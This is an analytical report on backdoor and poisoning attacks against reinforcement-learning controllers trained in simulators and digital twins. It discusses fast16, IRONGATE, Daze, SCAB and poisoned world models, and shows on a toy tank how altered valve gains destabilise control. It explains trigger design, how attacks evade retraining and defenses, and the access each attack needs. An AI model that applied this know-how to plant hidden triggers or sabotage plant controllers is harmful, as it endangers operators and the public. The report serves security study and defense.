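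A learning algorithm has no outside knowledge of how a tank should behave, so it can't find a result suspicious the way an engineer can. Suppose someone alters the toy tank's simulator so that, whenever the error x is above 1, the next error comes out 0.5 lower than it should. An engineer watching a simulated run might notice water disappearing and look for a leak in the model. The algorithm would learn to drain less. At an error of 2, it would learn a valve action of about −1.49 instead of −1.98, leaving the real level about 0.51 too high after one step.

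On the other hand, a controller eventually runs on a real plant, whose measurements can contradict the simulator. The engineers fast16 probably targeted had much less to compare their results with. Albright believes that by 2005 Iran's remaining weapons research relied on computer simulation without physical tests. An industrial team that trains a controller usually has years of plant records and can try the controller under supervision, so it would be more likely to notice a large, general falsification of the simulator. It could still miss a falsification limited to rare conditions, because the records may contain few examples of those conditions.

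### Later cases

The closest later case is IRONGATE. Homan, McBride and Caldwell (2016), of the security company FireEye, described it after finding several versions in late 2015. It attacked a simulated process connected to PLCSIM, a Siemens program that engineers use to test control code before installing it in a plant. IRONGATE recorded five seconds of normal readings and replayed them to the monitoring software while it sent different values to the simulated controller.

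Siemens confirmed that IRONGATE would not work against its operational control systems. Homan and colleagues found no victims or campaign and concluded that IRONGATE was a test, a proof of concept or research. In Dark Reading's *Shades Of Stuxnet Spotted In Newly Found ICS/SCADA Malware*, Caldwell wondered whether someone was rehearsing an attack on a real plant or a researcher was showing what could be done. The malware's search for folders named "move-to-operational" is relevant to controllers developed in simulation, because Homan and colleagues thought such a folder might be a staging area for code on its way to a plant.

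Criminals have also broken into MathWorks, a major simulation vendor whose Simulink software is widely used to model and design control systems. MathWorks' *May 2025 Ransomware Attack* (2025) records the recovery of the company's online services, and Teiss' *MathWorks confirms ransomware breach exposing data of more than 10,000 people* dates the intrusion to April, about a month before the outages. The attack shows that intruders can get inside a company whose software many other companies trust, but it is not evidence that anyone altered Simulink.

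As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case after fast16 of anyone sabotaging an engineering simulator in real use, and no public case at all of anyone sabotaging a simulator to poison an industrial controller. Symantec wrote in May that it did not know whether a modern version of fast16 exists. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because the one known example took so long to become public.

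### Easier routes into a plant

An intruder who can rewrite a plant's simulator may also be able to steal passwords, encrypt servers or change the plant's settings directly. Attackers have usually preferred these methods. Google Cloud's *Strengthen Security for Mission Critical OT and ICS*, an undated sales brief, states that all known attacks on industrial control systems in more than ten years used basic techniques and malware for Windows or Linux. Its timeline runs to 2022 and could include only discovered attacks. Fast16, for example, was about 17 years old by then, but no one had described it publicly.

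Also, people with access to the simulator often have no access to the plant, contrary to the objection's assumption. The contractor that builds a process model, the maintainer of a Python package and the operator of a cloud training service may have no account on the plant's network. For a dishonest employee of one of these suppliers, tampering with the simulator could be the only way to affect the plant.

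Simulator tampering makes little sense for ordinary criminals who want a ransom, because they have to tell the victim about the attack. It could suit a state or a supplier's employee with a grudge. Whoever wrote fast16 probably wanted to slow a program down without its engineers learning why, and a direct attack on equipment would have been a poor way to do that.

Sabotaging simulation software may also require rare skills. Vikram Thakur of Symantec told Zetter that the expertise needed to create fast16 was "massive". Its developers had to alter several builds of compiled commercial programs from the outside and understand the physics well enough to choose which numbers to change. A maintainer of an open-source training environment has an easier job, because the dynamics may be a few lines of readable code, but would still need to know a good deal about the plant to cause a particular kind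 of harm.

AI may be lowering the technical part of this barrier. Symantec's *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* (November 2026) describes intruders who failed with hand-typed commands, then made rapid progress the next day with commands that an AI model had apparently written. Symantec had investigated dozens of AI-assisted attacks since May. However, *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that only 12 of the 405 AI-linked malware samples examined by Palo Alto Networks reached computers in real use. Both reports concern general computer intrusions, so they provide little information about whether AI can supply the plant knowledge that simulator sabotage needs.

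### Delivering the trigger

If an odd pattern in the sensor readings triggers a backdoor, someone has to feed that pattern to the controller. Doing so may require the same access to the plant that the attacker originally lacked, which is a serious obstacle for a distant supplier.

A plant condition can serve as the trigger instead, so nobody has to send a signal. In the tank, it might be an error of −3, which occurs whenever the water supply fails for long enough. Fast16 also waited for a condition, but its developers could count on that condition because it arose in the simulations they wanted to disrupt. An attacker who relies on a plant condition gives up control over the timing. A common condition would probably come up while engineers were still testing the controller, and a rare one might not occur for years. The operators at ENEOS Materials would probably have seen the controller's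 response to any monthly condition during their six-month review, but perhaps not to one that occurs every few years.

Tampering can also make a controller slightly wrong all the time. This needs no trigger, so the objection does not apply to it.

### Differences between simulators and real plants

Controllers often perform worse on a plant than in simulation, as happened with the Darmstadt heating network, and a planted behavior could also work less well there. It might also fade if engineers continue training on data from the plant. Fast16 provides no evidence on whether a planted behavior would survive either change, because it only had to show an engineer a wrong number.

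The gap protects a plant more when the attack has to be precise. A backdoored controller that opens the tank's valve fully will raise the level too far whether b is 1 or 0.8, but a small error in b would spoil an attack that needs the level to stop exactly 0.5 above the target. The gap does not always stop a backdoor, since Rathbun and colleagues have carried one from a simulator to real robots, but there appears to be no public demonstration on an industrial process.

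The gap can also help an attacker, because a team used to errors as large as the Darmstadt simulator's might not investigate a similar error caused by sabotage.

### Independent safety systems

A float switch that closes the tank's inlet at a fixed height and has no connection to the learned controller would prevent an overflow even if a backdoor made the controller open the valve fully. Real plants have similar protection, such as the limits, alarms and interlocks around the ENEOS controller. These systems are a good reason to doubt that a poisoned controller alone would cause a disaster at a well-protected plant.

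They offer less protection against losses within the permitted range. The tank's controller could hold the level 0.5 too high, or move the valve back and forth until it wore out, without triggering the switch. In a chemical plant, the equivalent might be wasted steam, a product that fails its quality tests or repeated shutdowns triggered by the safety system. Albright attributes similarly undramatic harm to fast16.

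The protection must also be independent. To counter attacks like IRONGATE, Homan and colleagues recommend using separate sensors and comparing their readings with the expected state of the process. The float switch has its own sensor, but engineers must choose the switch's height. If they do so with an altered simulator that understates how fast the tank fills, they may set the switch too high to stop the water in time. The alteration would then cause a common-mode failure, in which one cause defeats two safeguards that were assumed to be independent.

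## How can a dishonest simulator plant a behavior that waits for a trigger?

Earlier backdoor attacks, such as TrojDRL, SleeperNets and Q-Incept, relied on reading or changing rewards, so a supplier who never sees the customer's reward code can't use them. Daze, the attack that Rathbun and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, doesn't need that access. The altered simulator interferes with the controller's actions without changing the rewards, and the controller learns the planted behavior even though the customer's reward code works as intended.

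### How Daze works

Most of the time, a Daze simulator runs like an honest one. In a small, random fraction of steps, it adds a trigger to the observation. If the controller responds with the attacker's target action, the simulator discards that action, shows the ordinary observation without the trigger and lets the controller choose again, so the target action has no consequences. If the controller responds with anything else, the simulator ignores its choices for a few steps and executes random actions. Rathbun and colleagues call the controller "dazed" during these steps. The simulator also marks the observations so that a learning algorithm can detect when the controller is dazed.

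Random actions usually lead to bad states, which the reward code correctly scores as bad. Over many episodes, the algorithm learns that when the trigger is visible, one action is safe and the others tend to be followed by low rewards. The supplier doesn't need to know the task, because random actions work poorly for almost any task.

The simulated physics stay correct throughout. An engineer who read the tank's dynamics would find x + b·u with b = 1, and the level responds correctly to whatever valve action the simulator executes. During a dazed step, however, the simulator executes a different action from the one the controller chose.

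Suppose the tank's valve action can range from −3 to 3, the level is on target and the attacker's target action is +3, a fully open valve. For simplicity, let the interruption last one step. A random action between −3 and 3 has an average square of 3, so the expected squared error after that step is 3. Correcting the error adds about 1.01 to the penalty per unit of squared error, so the expected penalty is about 3. If the controller responds to the trigger with +3, the valve does not move and the level stays on target. The penalty is then 0, or 0.09 if the reward code penalizes the movement the controller requested.

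| Response to the trigger when x = 0 | Penalty in the dishonest simulator | Penalty in the real tank |
|---|---|---|
| u = +3, the attacker's target action | 0 to 0.09 | About 9.2 |
| u = 0, the correct action | About 3 | 0 |

The real valve carries out the order, so a controller trained this way would open it fully whenever the trigger appeared, and the level would rise 3 units above its target. Longer interruptions during training reinforce this behavior more strongly because the errors accumulate. Two random steps in a row would incur a penalty of at least 9.1.

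For tasks with continuous actions, Rathbun and colleagues made the interruption longer the further the chosen action was from the target. The learning algorithm can then approach the target action gradually instead of having to find it by chance.

### Why the best policy obeys the trigger

Rathbun and colleagues prove two theorems about Daze, both of which assume that random actions are never part of the best policy. The tank meets this assumption because a random valve action is worse on average than −0.99·x at every level.

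According to the first theorem, any policy that is optimal in the dishonest simulator takes the target action whenever the trigger is visible. According to the second, such a policy is also optimal in the honest simulator as long as no trigger appears.

The highest total reward available is the same in both simulators. It can't be higher in the dishonest one, because everything there follows ordinary physics, driven by either the controller's own actions or random ones, and a controller in the honest simulator could take the same actions. It isn't lower either, because a controller that always responds to the trigger with the target action is never dazed.

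A policy that sometimes ignores the trigger spends some steps acting at random. By assumption this costs it reward, so it can't be optimal, which proves the first theorem. The second follows because an optimal policy is never dazed. It earns the maximum reward through its own actions under ordinary physics, so it would do equally well in the honest simulator.

The assumption can fail in some states. If the tank's reward code ignored errors smaller than 5, a few random valve movements near the target might not reduce the reward. Rathbun and colleagues argue that the results should still hold if the controller can later reach a state where acting at random is harmful.

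Two limits matter more in practice. First, the theorems describe optimal policies, whereas real training produces an approximation whose quality they don't establish. Second, they require triggered observations to be distinct from every normal one. A tank error of −3 doesn't meet this requirement, because a failed water supply can cause it without any attacker. A controller that misbehaved at −3 would also perform worse in ordinary operation. The second theorem's guarantee of normal performance therefore doesn't cover plant conditions, which are the only triggers that can occur without anyone delivering them.

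### Results in simulation

Rathbun and colleagues tested Daze on three standard MuJoCo tasks: Half Cheetah (a two-legged running figure), Hopper (a one-legged figure) and Reacher (a jointed arm). The trigger appeared in 1% of training steps. The target action set every motor to −1, which makes the figures fall over or stop. They counted a response as a success if every motor's setting was within 0.2 of −1.

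They also tested four Atari games and two robot tasks of their own. In the Atari games, the trigger was a small checkerboard in the corner of the screen, and the rate was 0.3%. In Intersection, a robot must wait for another robot to pass before it crosses. In Waiter, a robot carries a ball on a plate to a table. The table gives results from the simulated versions, averaged over five training runs with PPO, a common learning algorithm.

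| Task | Attack success rate | Benign return with Daze | Benign return without poisoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 1,627.8 | 1,736.3 | −6% |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 2,321.5 | 2,085.4 | +11% |
| Reacher | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 | 0.3 points better |
| Intersection | 92.3% | 226.7 | 238.4 | −5% |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 392.7 | 441.3 | −11% |
| Q*bert | 99.3% | 18,052 | 17,322 | +4% |
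| Frogger | 99.9% | 479.8 | 380.4 | +26% |
| Pacman | 99.4% | 591.8 | 628.7 | −6% |
| Breakout | 97.6% | 465.6 | 476.5 | −2% |

The attack success rates are high in every task, but the benign returns are harder to interpret. Rathbun and colleagues write that the MuJoCo tasks showed no drop, although Half Cheetah's average return fell by about 6%. That gap is about one standard deviation, and other tasks improved, so it may be chance. In Waiter the average fell by 11%, and the standard deviation was 89, compared with 19 for unpoisoned controllers. Daze may well reduce performance in some tasks, but five training runs are too few to measure a small effect. An operator would find such a loss hard to notice anyway, because they would need a second controller trained in an honest simulator for comparison.

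Daze also disturbs more than 1% of training steps, because the 1% rate excludes the dazed steps. These made up another 2.0% of steps in Half Cheetah and 2.3% in Intersection, but only 0.3% in Hopper. The success rate also depends on how long the interruptions last, and in Hopper it was only 25% to 40% at the weakest setting.

Daze works with more than one learning algorithm. With TD3, another common method, success rates on the three MuJoCo tasks were between 99.5% and 100%. With DQN, an older method for tasks with a fixed list of actions, success on Breakout was only 74% at the 0.3% rate and 90% at 1%. The unpoisoned Hopper score for TD3 is identical to the one for PPO, including its standard deviation, which suggests a copying error and makes that comparison look unreliable.

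The trigger in the MuJoCo tests was artificial. Rathbun and colleagues appended a flag to the list of numbers the controller receives, because they wanted to compare attacks rather than triggers. No instrument on a real machine produces such a flag. If the tank's engineers passed only the level error x to their controller, they would unknowingly remove the flag. The MuJoCo results show that the training method works once a controller has a clear signal, but not that an attacker could supply one in practice. The robot tasks are better evidence on whether an attacker could.

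### Results on real robots

For the robot tasks, the trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hung from the ceiling, which the robots saw through depth cameras. During training, the simulator slightly varied the shape's position and size, so the controller did not depend on one exact image.

The team moved the trained policies to two Turtlebots, which are small wheeled robots, and a larger Fetch robot with an arm. Without the foam shape, the Turtlebot waited for the other robot and crossed safely. With the shape in view, it began to stop, then drove on and crashed into the other robot. The Fetch robot delivered its ball when the shape was absent, but spun left into a wall and dropped the ball when it was present.

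Rathbun and colleagues describe this as the first transfer of a reinforcement learning backdoor to real robots. Their evidence is videos and speed measurements from two runs of each task. They report no success rate over many trials, so the evidence shows that transfer is possible but not how often it works. To make transfer easier, they also built each simulator to match the real room closely, with flat walls to keep background objects out of view.

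### Would Daze work on a process or grid controller?

Process and grid controllers, on which nobody appears to have tested Daze, differ from the tested ones in ways that could weaken the attack.

A running figure falls over after a few bad movements, but many industrial processes respond slowly. Suppose the tank's valve gain is 0.1 instead of 1. One random valve action when the level is on target would lead to later penalties of only about 0.05. That is less than the 0.09 penalty the reward code may apply for requesting a movement of 3, so the controller would earn more reward by ignoring the trigger. A longer interruption would change this comparison, but the high success rates in MuJoCo may not hold for a slow plant.

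The trigger would also have to take a different form. It can be an extra object when the controller sees images, but a process controller typically reads a list of temperatures, pressures and flows, each of which engineers can trace to an instrument. The trigger would have to be an unusual combination of those readings.

On the other hand, Daze requires little knowledge of the plant. The attacker does not have to work out which parameter to falsify, or by how much, to cause a particular error. The supplier of a general-purpose simulator could use it against customers with very different tasks, although choosing a harmful target action would still take some understanding of each task.

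### Poisoning by agents inside the simulator

Some simulators contain other agents besides the controller in training, such as the other cars in a driving simulator or the other traders in a market simulator. Developers often download these agents ready-made. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025, presented at the ICML conference in 2026), Liu, Cullen and colleagues showed that such an agent can plant a backdoor using only its ordinary moves. They call the attack SCAB, for Supply-Chain Backdoor.

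In the main experiments, the supplied agent is the opponent in a two-player video game. It usually plays to win, but now and then it makes the trigger moves, which in most tests means doing nothing for four steps. If the learning player responds with the moves the attacker wants, the agent starts losing on purpose. In Boxing it stops punching and moves its head into the other player's fist, and in Pong it avoids the ball. After giving away a set number of points, it returns to normal play. If the learning player responds in any other way, the agent keeps trying to win.

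The learning player's reward code accurately records all the easy points, so its learning algorithm reinforces a certain response to four idle steps. The attacker never sees the player's observations, rewards or policy. The supplied agent infers the player's moves from what it can see of the game. A small neural network did this with more than 99.5% accuracy.

Rathbun and colleagues call Daze "the first and only" backdoor attack of its kind that needs no access to rewards. SCAB arguably fits that description too, and Liu and colleagues described it in May 2025, before Daze was published. Daze penalizes the wrong response, while SCAB rewards the desired one in competitive tasks and also uses penalties when the supplied agent is a teammate.

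In SCAB's headline results, poisoning 3% of the training experience activates more than 90% of triggers and cuts the victim's return by 80%. These are best cases, and the conference abstract of *Fox in the Henhouse* now describes the success rate as a peak. Liu and colleagues tested twelve combinations of three games, two learning algorithms and two types of neural network. The success rate exceeded 90% in only one, Boxing with PPO and a network with memory of earlier steps, where it was 91.3%. The lowest rate was 31.4%, in Pong, and the median was about 51%. Networks with memory were more vulnerable for every pairing of game and algorithm, probably because the reward arrives some time after the behavior that earns it.

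The loss of return depends on how often the attacker uses the trigger after training. In Boxing, the average return fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when trigger moves took up 30% of the steps, but only to 67.9 when they took up 10%. An attacker who wants a large effect must therefore use the trigger often, and an observer might notice that.

SCAB can also reduce performance when nobody uses the trigger. In one version of Pong, the return without triggers was 18.9 after clean training, 15.3 with 3% poisoning and 12.2 with 5%. In a test with continuous actions, where scores are negative, the return without triggers fell from −24.4 to −42.7. A poisoned player performs closest to normal at low poisoning rates, where the attack success rate is usually lower too.

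Liu and colleagues point out that the agent the attacker supplies has to track its score and switch between ways of playing, which takes more than a plain neural network. A customer who expected only a file of network weights might wonder why the agent came with extra code.

### When does a digital twin contain such agents?

SCAB needs something in the simulator that reacts to the controller and affects its rewards. A digital twin of a single tank with a random inflow contains nothing that could carry out the attack. Neither could a recording of last year's water demand, because it plays back the same way whatever the controller does.

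Suppose the tank supplies a factory, and the twin includes a model of the factory that another company trained to behave like a real customer. The simulated factory's demand normally varies, so the tank's level is hard to hold. Occasionally the factory stops drawing water for four steps. If the controller then opens the valve, the factory draws water at a constant rate for a long time, and the controller collects high rewards. The controller will learn to open the valve after a four-step pause, provided it gains more reward during the easy period than it loses from the temporary rise in level.

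The same arrangement could exist in any twin that includes other parties' decisions. A grid twin might contain simulated electricity traders, or batteries and vehicle chargers that other companies operate. Several learned controllers may also train together, each as part of the others' environment. If they come from different suppliers, unlike Yokogawa's at the Aramco gas plant, one supplier's controller can influence what the others learn.

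SCAB would also make the trigger easier to deliver, because anyone who controls the real factory's demand can stop drawing water for four steps without access to the tank's controls. However, Liu and colleagues tested only games and other simple simulated contests, and an industrial customer has less freedom to reward the controller than a Boxing opponent, who can lose on purpose. A real factory needs water, so it can't offer the controller long periods of ideal demand, but a simulated factory can do so during training, which is when the reward matters.

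### Simulators that are themselves learned

No independent team appears to have published a replication of either attack. The closest follow-up work is on world models, neural networks trained to predict what happens after an action. Some digital twins are world models, because engineers build them by training a neural network on plant records instead of writing out the equations.

*When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026), which shares no authors with the Daze paper, studied a supplier who releases a poisoned world model. The model converts any image containing the trigger into one chosen internal state. From that state, it predicts a stable future if the controller takes the target action and a lasting failure after any other action. The customer, using clean data and its own reward function, then trains a controller inside the model.

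As in Daze, every response except one appears to end badly, but here the customer's training run contains no triggers. The controller learns the target action for an internal state that also occurs in normal training, and the trigger later puts the model into that state. In the strongest settings, the controller took the target action in every triggered step. The poisoned models kept at least about 75% of their success on clean tasks, so the loss could be considerable. All the tests were in software.

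The attacker supplies the simulator in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, but in *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026), the attacker alters the video frames that a customer feeds into an untampered world model. The altered frames make the model's predictions collapse unless the controller takes the target action. Altering 5% of starting states planted a backdoor in a simple navigation task without reducing normal performance. Several of the researchers also worked on Daze, so the result is not independent confirmation, and they say the attack is still untested in more realistic training pipelines.

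One poisoned model can affect many controllers. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, a survey from July 2026, points out that a compromised world model may generate large amounts of training data for policies that were never exposed to the original attack. Operators of a plant that bought only the finished controller might not know that a world model was used to train it.

### How much access does each attack need?

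Liu and colleagues argue that earlier attacks assumed so much control over training that the attacker would hardly need a backdoor. Someone who can rewrite the rewards and the policy already controls the result. *UNIDOOR*, an attack published in January 2025, takes the older approach of altering states, actions and rewards together. The newer attacks need less access, so more of the people who handle a simulator could carry them out.

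| Attack | Access to dynamics | Access to observations | Access to rewards | What activates the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daze | Replaces the controller's actions for a few steps | Adds the trigger and marks dazed steps | None | The trigger in the controller's observations |
| SCAB | Only through the supplied agent's legal moves | Only the supplied agent's own | None | Another agent making the trigger moves |
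| Poisoned world model of Riaño and colleagues | Full control before release, none afterward | Controls how the model interprets images | None | The trigger in an image |
| *UNIDOOR* | Can change the recorded action | Can insert the trigger | Can change them | The trigger in the controller's observations |

Daze still requires the attacker to control what the simulator does at every training step. A simulator vendor, the maintainer of an environment package or a cloud training service could have that control, but a supplier who delivers only a table of valve parameters could not. SCAB needs the least access, but it works only where the simulator contains agents.

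Hiding the reward code from suppliers does not stop any of the first three attacks. It may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as protecting trade secrets, but a company should not treat it as a defense against backdoors.

### Defenses published since

Rathbun and colleagues found no existing defense that applied directly to Daze. Many defenses use clean training data to establish what normal behavior looks like, and a customer whose only simulator is dishonest has no clean data. As an immediate precaution, they recommend using simulators whose code the customer can inspect, though they note that inspection can miss tampering.

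Further training does not reliably remove the planted behavior. Liu and colleagues trained a SCAB-poisoned player against normal opponents for another 128,000 steps, but the attack's success rate fell only from 83.2% to 69.5%. When Riaño and colleagues retrained poisoned world models on clean data, moderate retraining could leave the triggered failure in place, and retraining strong enough to remove it seriously damaged normal control. *TrojanWorld* (2026), which covers another attack on world models, also reports that no tested procedure fully removed the backdoor while preserving normal performance.

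Two newer defenses work without retraining. One of them, *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), monitors how a controller distributes its choices among actions. A backdoor tends to shift that distribution slightly, even when no trigger is present. If the shift persists, *BehaviorGuard* sometimes replaces the controller's action with one that was typical at the same point in earlier, clean runs. In Breakout, this raised the average score of a controller under attack by TrojDRL from 33 to 518. The original controller averaged 445 in clean conditions.

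Yu and colleagues mention SCAB but did not test it or Daze. Their method also needs records of clean behavior, which brings back the original problem. The replacement actions would be risky in a plant because the software selects them by time step without checking the present state. For the tank, it might repeat the usual valve action for step 40 even if the level was now much higher. Yu and colleagues partly leave continuous actions, which most valves need, for future work.

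*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searches for the trigger itself. It tries many sequences of inputs in a simulator and concentrates on those that make the controller's reward fall. It needs no access to the neural network's weights. In a simulated contest between humanoid figures, it found triggers more than 99% of the time. It also worked on simulated wireless networks, which are the closest to infrastructure of any system tested in these studies.

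However, the search depends on a simulator that shows the damage. When a Daze simulator displays its own trigger, the target action has no effect, so the reward does not fall and the run looks normal. The search would have to insert the right trigger itself or run in a simulator from another source. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the search can miss rare triggers.

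## What can a wrong parameter in a digital twin do without any trigger?

Someone who can edit a digital twin's parameter file, but not its code, can change what a controller learns by replacing one number. The learning algorithm then optimizes the policy for a plant that differs from the real one, so the policy may be slow, wasteful or unstable on the real plant. Searching for a trigger won't reveal this tampering because there is no trigger.

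### How far off can the valve gain be?

Let r stand for the weight on valve movement in the toy tank's reward, so that the penalty at each step is x² + r·u², and let every later step count in full (γ = 1). As before, P·x² is the lowest possible total penalty from a starting error x. Substituting the best valve action into the equation for P gives

P = 1 + P − b²P² / (r + b²P).

Control engineers call this the Riccati equation, here for a plant with a single state. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, give the version for many states. The P on each side cancels, which leaves b²P² = r + b²P. The feedback gain k = bP / (r + b²P) is therefore equal to 1/(bP), and solving the quadratic for P gives

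k = 2 / (b + √(b² + 4r)).

The b in this formula comes from the twin. The real tank's valve gain is still 1, so each step multiplies the real error by 1 − k, and the level settles only if k is between 0 and 2. In the table, the level starts 2 units too high and there is no limit on how far the valve can move.

| Twin's b | Weight r | Gain k | Error after one step in the twin | Error after one step in the real tank | What the real level does |
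|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Settles almost at once |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 1.00 | Settles slowly |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1.93 | 0.07 | −1.85 | Swings, but settles |
| 0.48 | 0.01 | 2.00 | 0.08 | −2.00 | Swings forever |
| 0.25 | 0.01 | 3.51 | 0.25 | −5.02 | Diverges |
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.76 | Settles in several steps |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.88 | 1.56 | 0.23 | Settles quickly |

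If a twin understates the valve's strength, the controller learns to push too hard. At b = 0.5, the real level overshoots to −1.85, then 1.71, then −1.59, and takes about 60 steps to come within 1% of the original error. The tank is stable, but the total penalty is about 29 instead of 4. The absolute values of the valve actions add up to 52 units instead of 2, which would wear out a real valve.

With k = 2, the formula gives b = 0.5 − 2r, so for r = 0.01 the stability limit is exactly 0.48. At b = 0.25, the errors run 2, −5.0, 12.6, −31.5. A real valve can't move far enough to produce these swings. If its range were −3 to 3, the level would jump between 2 and −1 for as long as the controller ran. In the twin, the same controller brings the level close to its target in one step.

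Overstating the valve's strength does less harm. The controller becomes timid, and the level returns slowly but never becomes unstable.

The reward code also affects whether a wrong b makes the tank unstable. With r = 1, a twin with b = 0.25 produces a gain of only 0.88, and the real tank is stable, because the heavy penalty discourages the large valve movements that would otherwise compensate for a weak valve. As b shrinks toward zero, the gain k approaches 1/√r, so with any r of 0.25 or more, no positive value of b in the twin can make this tank unstable. The drawback is that the controller is slower even when the twin is correct.

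This protection does not carry over to every plant, because a cautious controller can be too weak for a plant whose error grows on its own. Fujinami and colleagues give an example in which the error grows by 5% per step without control, and the weight on control effort is 1,000. A controller designed from a model with 1% growth has a gain of about 0.042, which is too small to cancel the real growth, so the error keeps increasing. The tank has no such growth, so a cautious controller is safe there.

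Stability guarantees for this kind of controller are generally weaker in discrete time, where the controller acts at intervals, than in continuous time. According to *Guaranteed Stability Margins for Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulators* (2023), the continuous-time controller stays stable if the real plant responds at least half as strongly as the model, with no upper limit, so a twin could understate b by any factor without making the controller unstable. The tank's controller acts in discrete steps, and the valve keeps its setting for a whole step even after the level has passed the target.

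### Everywhere, or only in rare states

A wrong b that applies everywhere affects every correction the controller makes. If operators put the controller from the b = 0.5 twin on the real tank, they would see the level swing within a few steps. A smaller error is harder to notice but does less damage. With b = 0.8 in the twin, the gain is 1.23 and the real penalty rises by only 6%.

A change confined to rarely visited states can do more harm without showing up in normal operation. Suppose the twin uses the correct gain of 1 except when the error is below −2.5, where it uses 0.5. The controller learns the correct k of 0.99 for every other state. If the water supply fails and the error reaches −3, the controller applies a valve action of 5.77 instead of 2.97 once water is available again. The twin predicts an error of −0.11 after that step, but the real level goes from 3 units too low to 2.8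 units too high. The controller is then back in states where the twin was accurate, so it corrects the overshoot normally.

The failed water supply acts as the trigger here, and the effect of the alteration depends on physical details such as the valve's range. If the valve could move only between −3 and 3, the alteration would be almost harmless, because the correct response to an error of −3 is already close to fully open.

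The learning algorithm also has to visit the altered states often enough to learn from them. If it rarely does, the neural network will extrapolate from nearby states and may respond roughly correctly. Teams that start training episodes in rare states to prepare the controller for emergencies would also teach it the altered response.

### The smallest change that makes a chosen policy best

The tank has one parameter, so a formula can describe how that parameter affects the controller. For a simulator with many states, an attacker would have to work backwards from a particular policy to find a change in the dynamics that makes the learner learn it. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory for this problem.

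Their simulator has a finite number of states and actions, and each action leads to each possible next state with some probability. The attacker knows the true dynamics and rewards and picks a target policy. The attacker then looks for the smallest change to the transition probabilities that makes the target policy's average reward exceed every other policy's by at least a margin ε. For each state and action, Rakhsha and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the probabilities, and in the offline experiments they measure the size of an attack by the largest of these sums.

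Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker needs to check only the target policy's neighbors, which differ from it in a single state. With 100 states and two actions, there are 100 neighbors but about 10³⁰ policies in total, far too many to check.

Comparing the target policy with its neighbors is enough because the loss from a deviation can be calculated state by state. A neighbor's average reward falls short of the target policy's by the share of time it spends in the changed state, multiplied by the reward lost by deviating there once and then returning to the target policy. A policy that deviates in many states loses reward in this way at each of them, so if every single deviation loses reward, no combination of deviations can gain any. The proof also shows that if the target policy beats every neighbor by at least ε, it beats every other policy by at least ε.

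An attacker who can change only the dynamics will sometimes fail, whereas a successful attack always exists for one who can change the rewards. The dynamics determine how often the controller collects each reward, but not what the rewards are. If all rewards differ by less than ε, no change in the dynamics can put one policy ahead of another by ε. The tank's rewards differ widely, from 0 on target to −9 at an error of 3, so this limit still allows a large gap between policies.

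Rakhsha and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees success. For each action the attacker wants to discourage, the target action's immediate advantage, plus the value of the states it leads to, must exceed the value of the worst state by a margin that increases with ε and with the time the target policy needs to get from one state to another. They prove this by constructing an attack that makes every unwanted action more likely to lead to the worst state. In a tank simulator, such an attack could make every gentle valve movement seem to risk an overflow.

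This attack falsifies only the outcomes of actions that the target policy never takes. If a controller has learned that policy, records of its operation on the real plant would therefore match the altered simulator's predictions.

### What the experiments found

The main test was a chain of four states in which the controller could move left or right. A move succeeded 90% of the time and otherwise led to a random state. The target policy was to move right in every state. Changing only the dynamics worked for margins up to 0.85, and no solution existed above that.

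*Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) extended the theory to discounted rewards and to attackers who change dynamics and rewards together. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit for changing only the dynamics was 0.75. A combined attack could succeed with much smaller changes than an attack on either one alone, both on the chain and in a navigation task with nine states. Forbidding changes to the target policy's own outcomes meant the attack needed larger changes, but it also made the attack much faster to compute. For a chain of 100 states, computing the combined attack took 273 seconds without this restriction and 1.3 seconds with it.

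The same approach worked on learners that explore step by step instead of planning from a finished model. These learners soon took mostly the target actions. In the restricted attack, the attacker then had to falsify outcomes only when a learner occasionally took another action.

These problems are tiny compared with an industrial simulator, and Rakhsha and colleagues leave large and continuous environments to future work. Their results show that the attack is possible in principle, but not how much an attacker would have to change a real process model.

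The theory also assumes a well-informed attacker. In *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, Sun, Huo and Huang (2020) argue that it is often unrealistic for an attacker to know and alter an environment's dynamics. Their attacker alters the experience a learner collects and doesn't need to know the dynamics. In *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, Li, Zhang and Wu (2024) describe an attacker who changes rewards and transitions without knowing the transition probabilities. The attacker uses samples to approximate the gradients that show how to adjust the attack. They tested the method in a maze.

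The objection is reasonable for a learner in the physical world, where nobody can edit friction, but much weaker for a digital twin, whose maintainers can read and change the dynamics. *Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2023) describes physical parameters of a training environment, such as surface friction, as easily accessible to third parties. Like an edit to b, the kind of attack it studies changes only these parameters and leaves the simulator's equations alone.

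### A controller designed from records

Many engineers compute a policy by estimating a linear model from plant records and solving the Riccati equation for that model, rather than training the policy by trial and error. Ma, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019) how to poison this procedure by changing only the rewards in the records.

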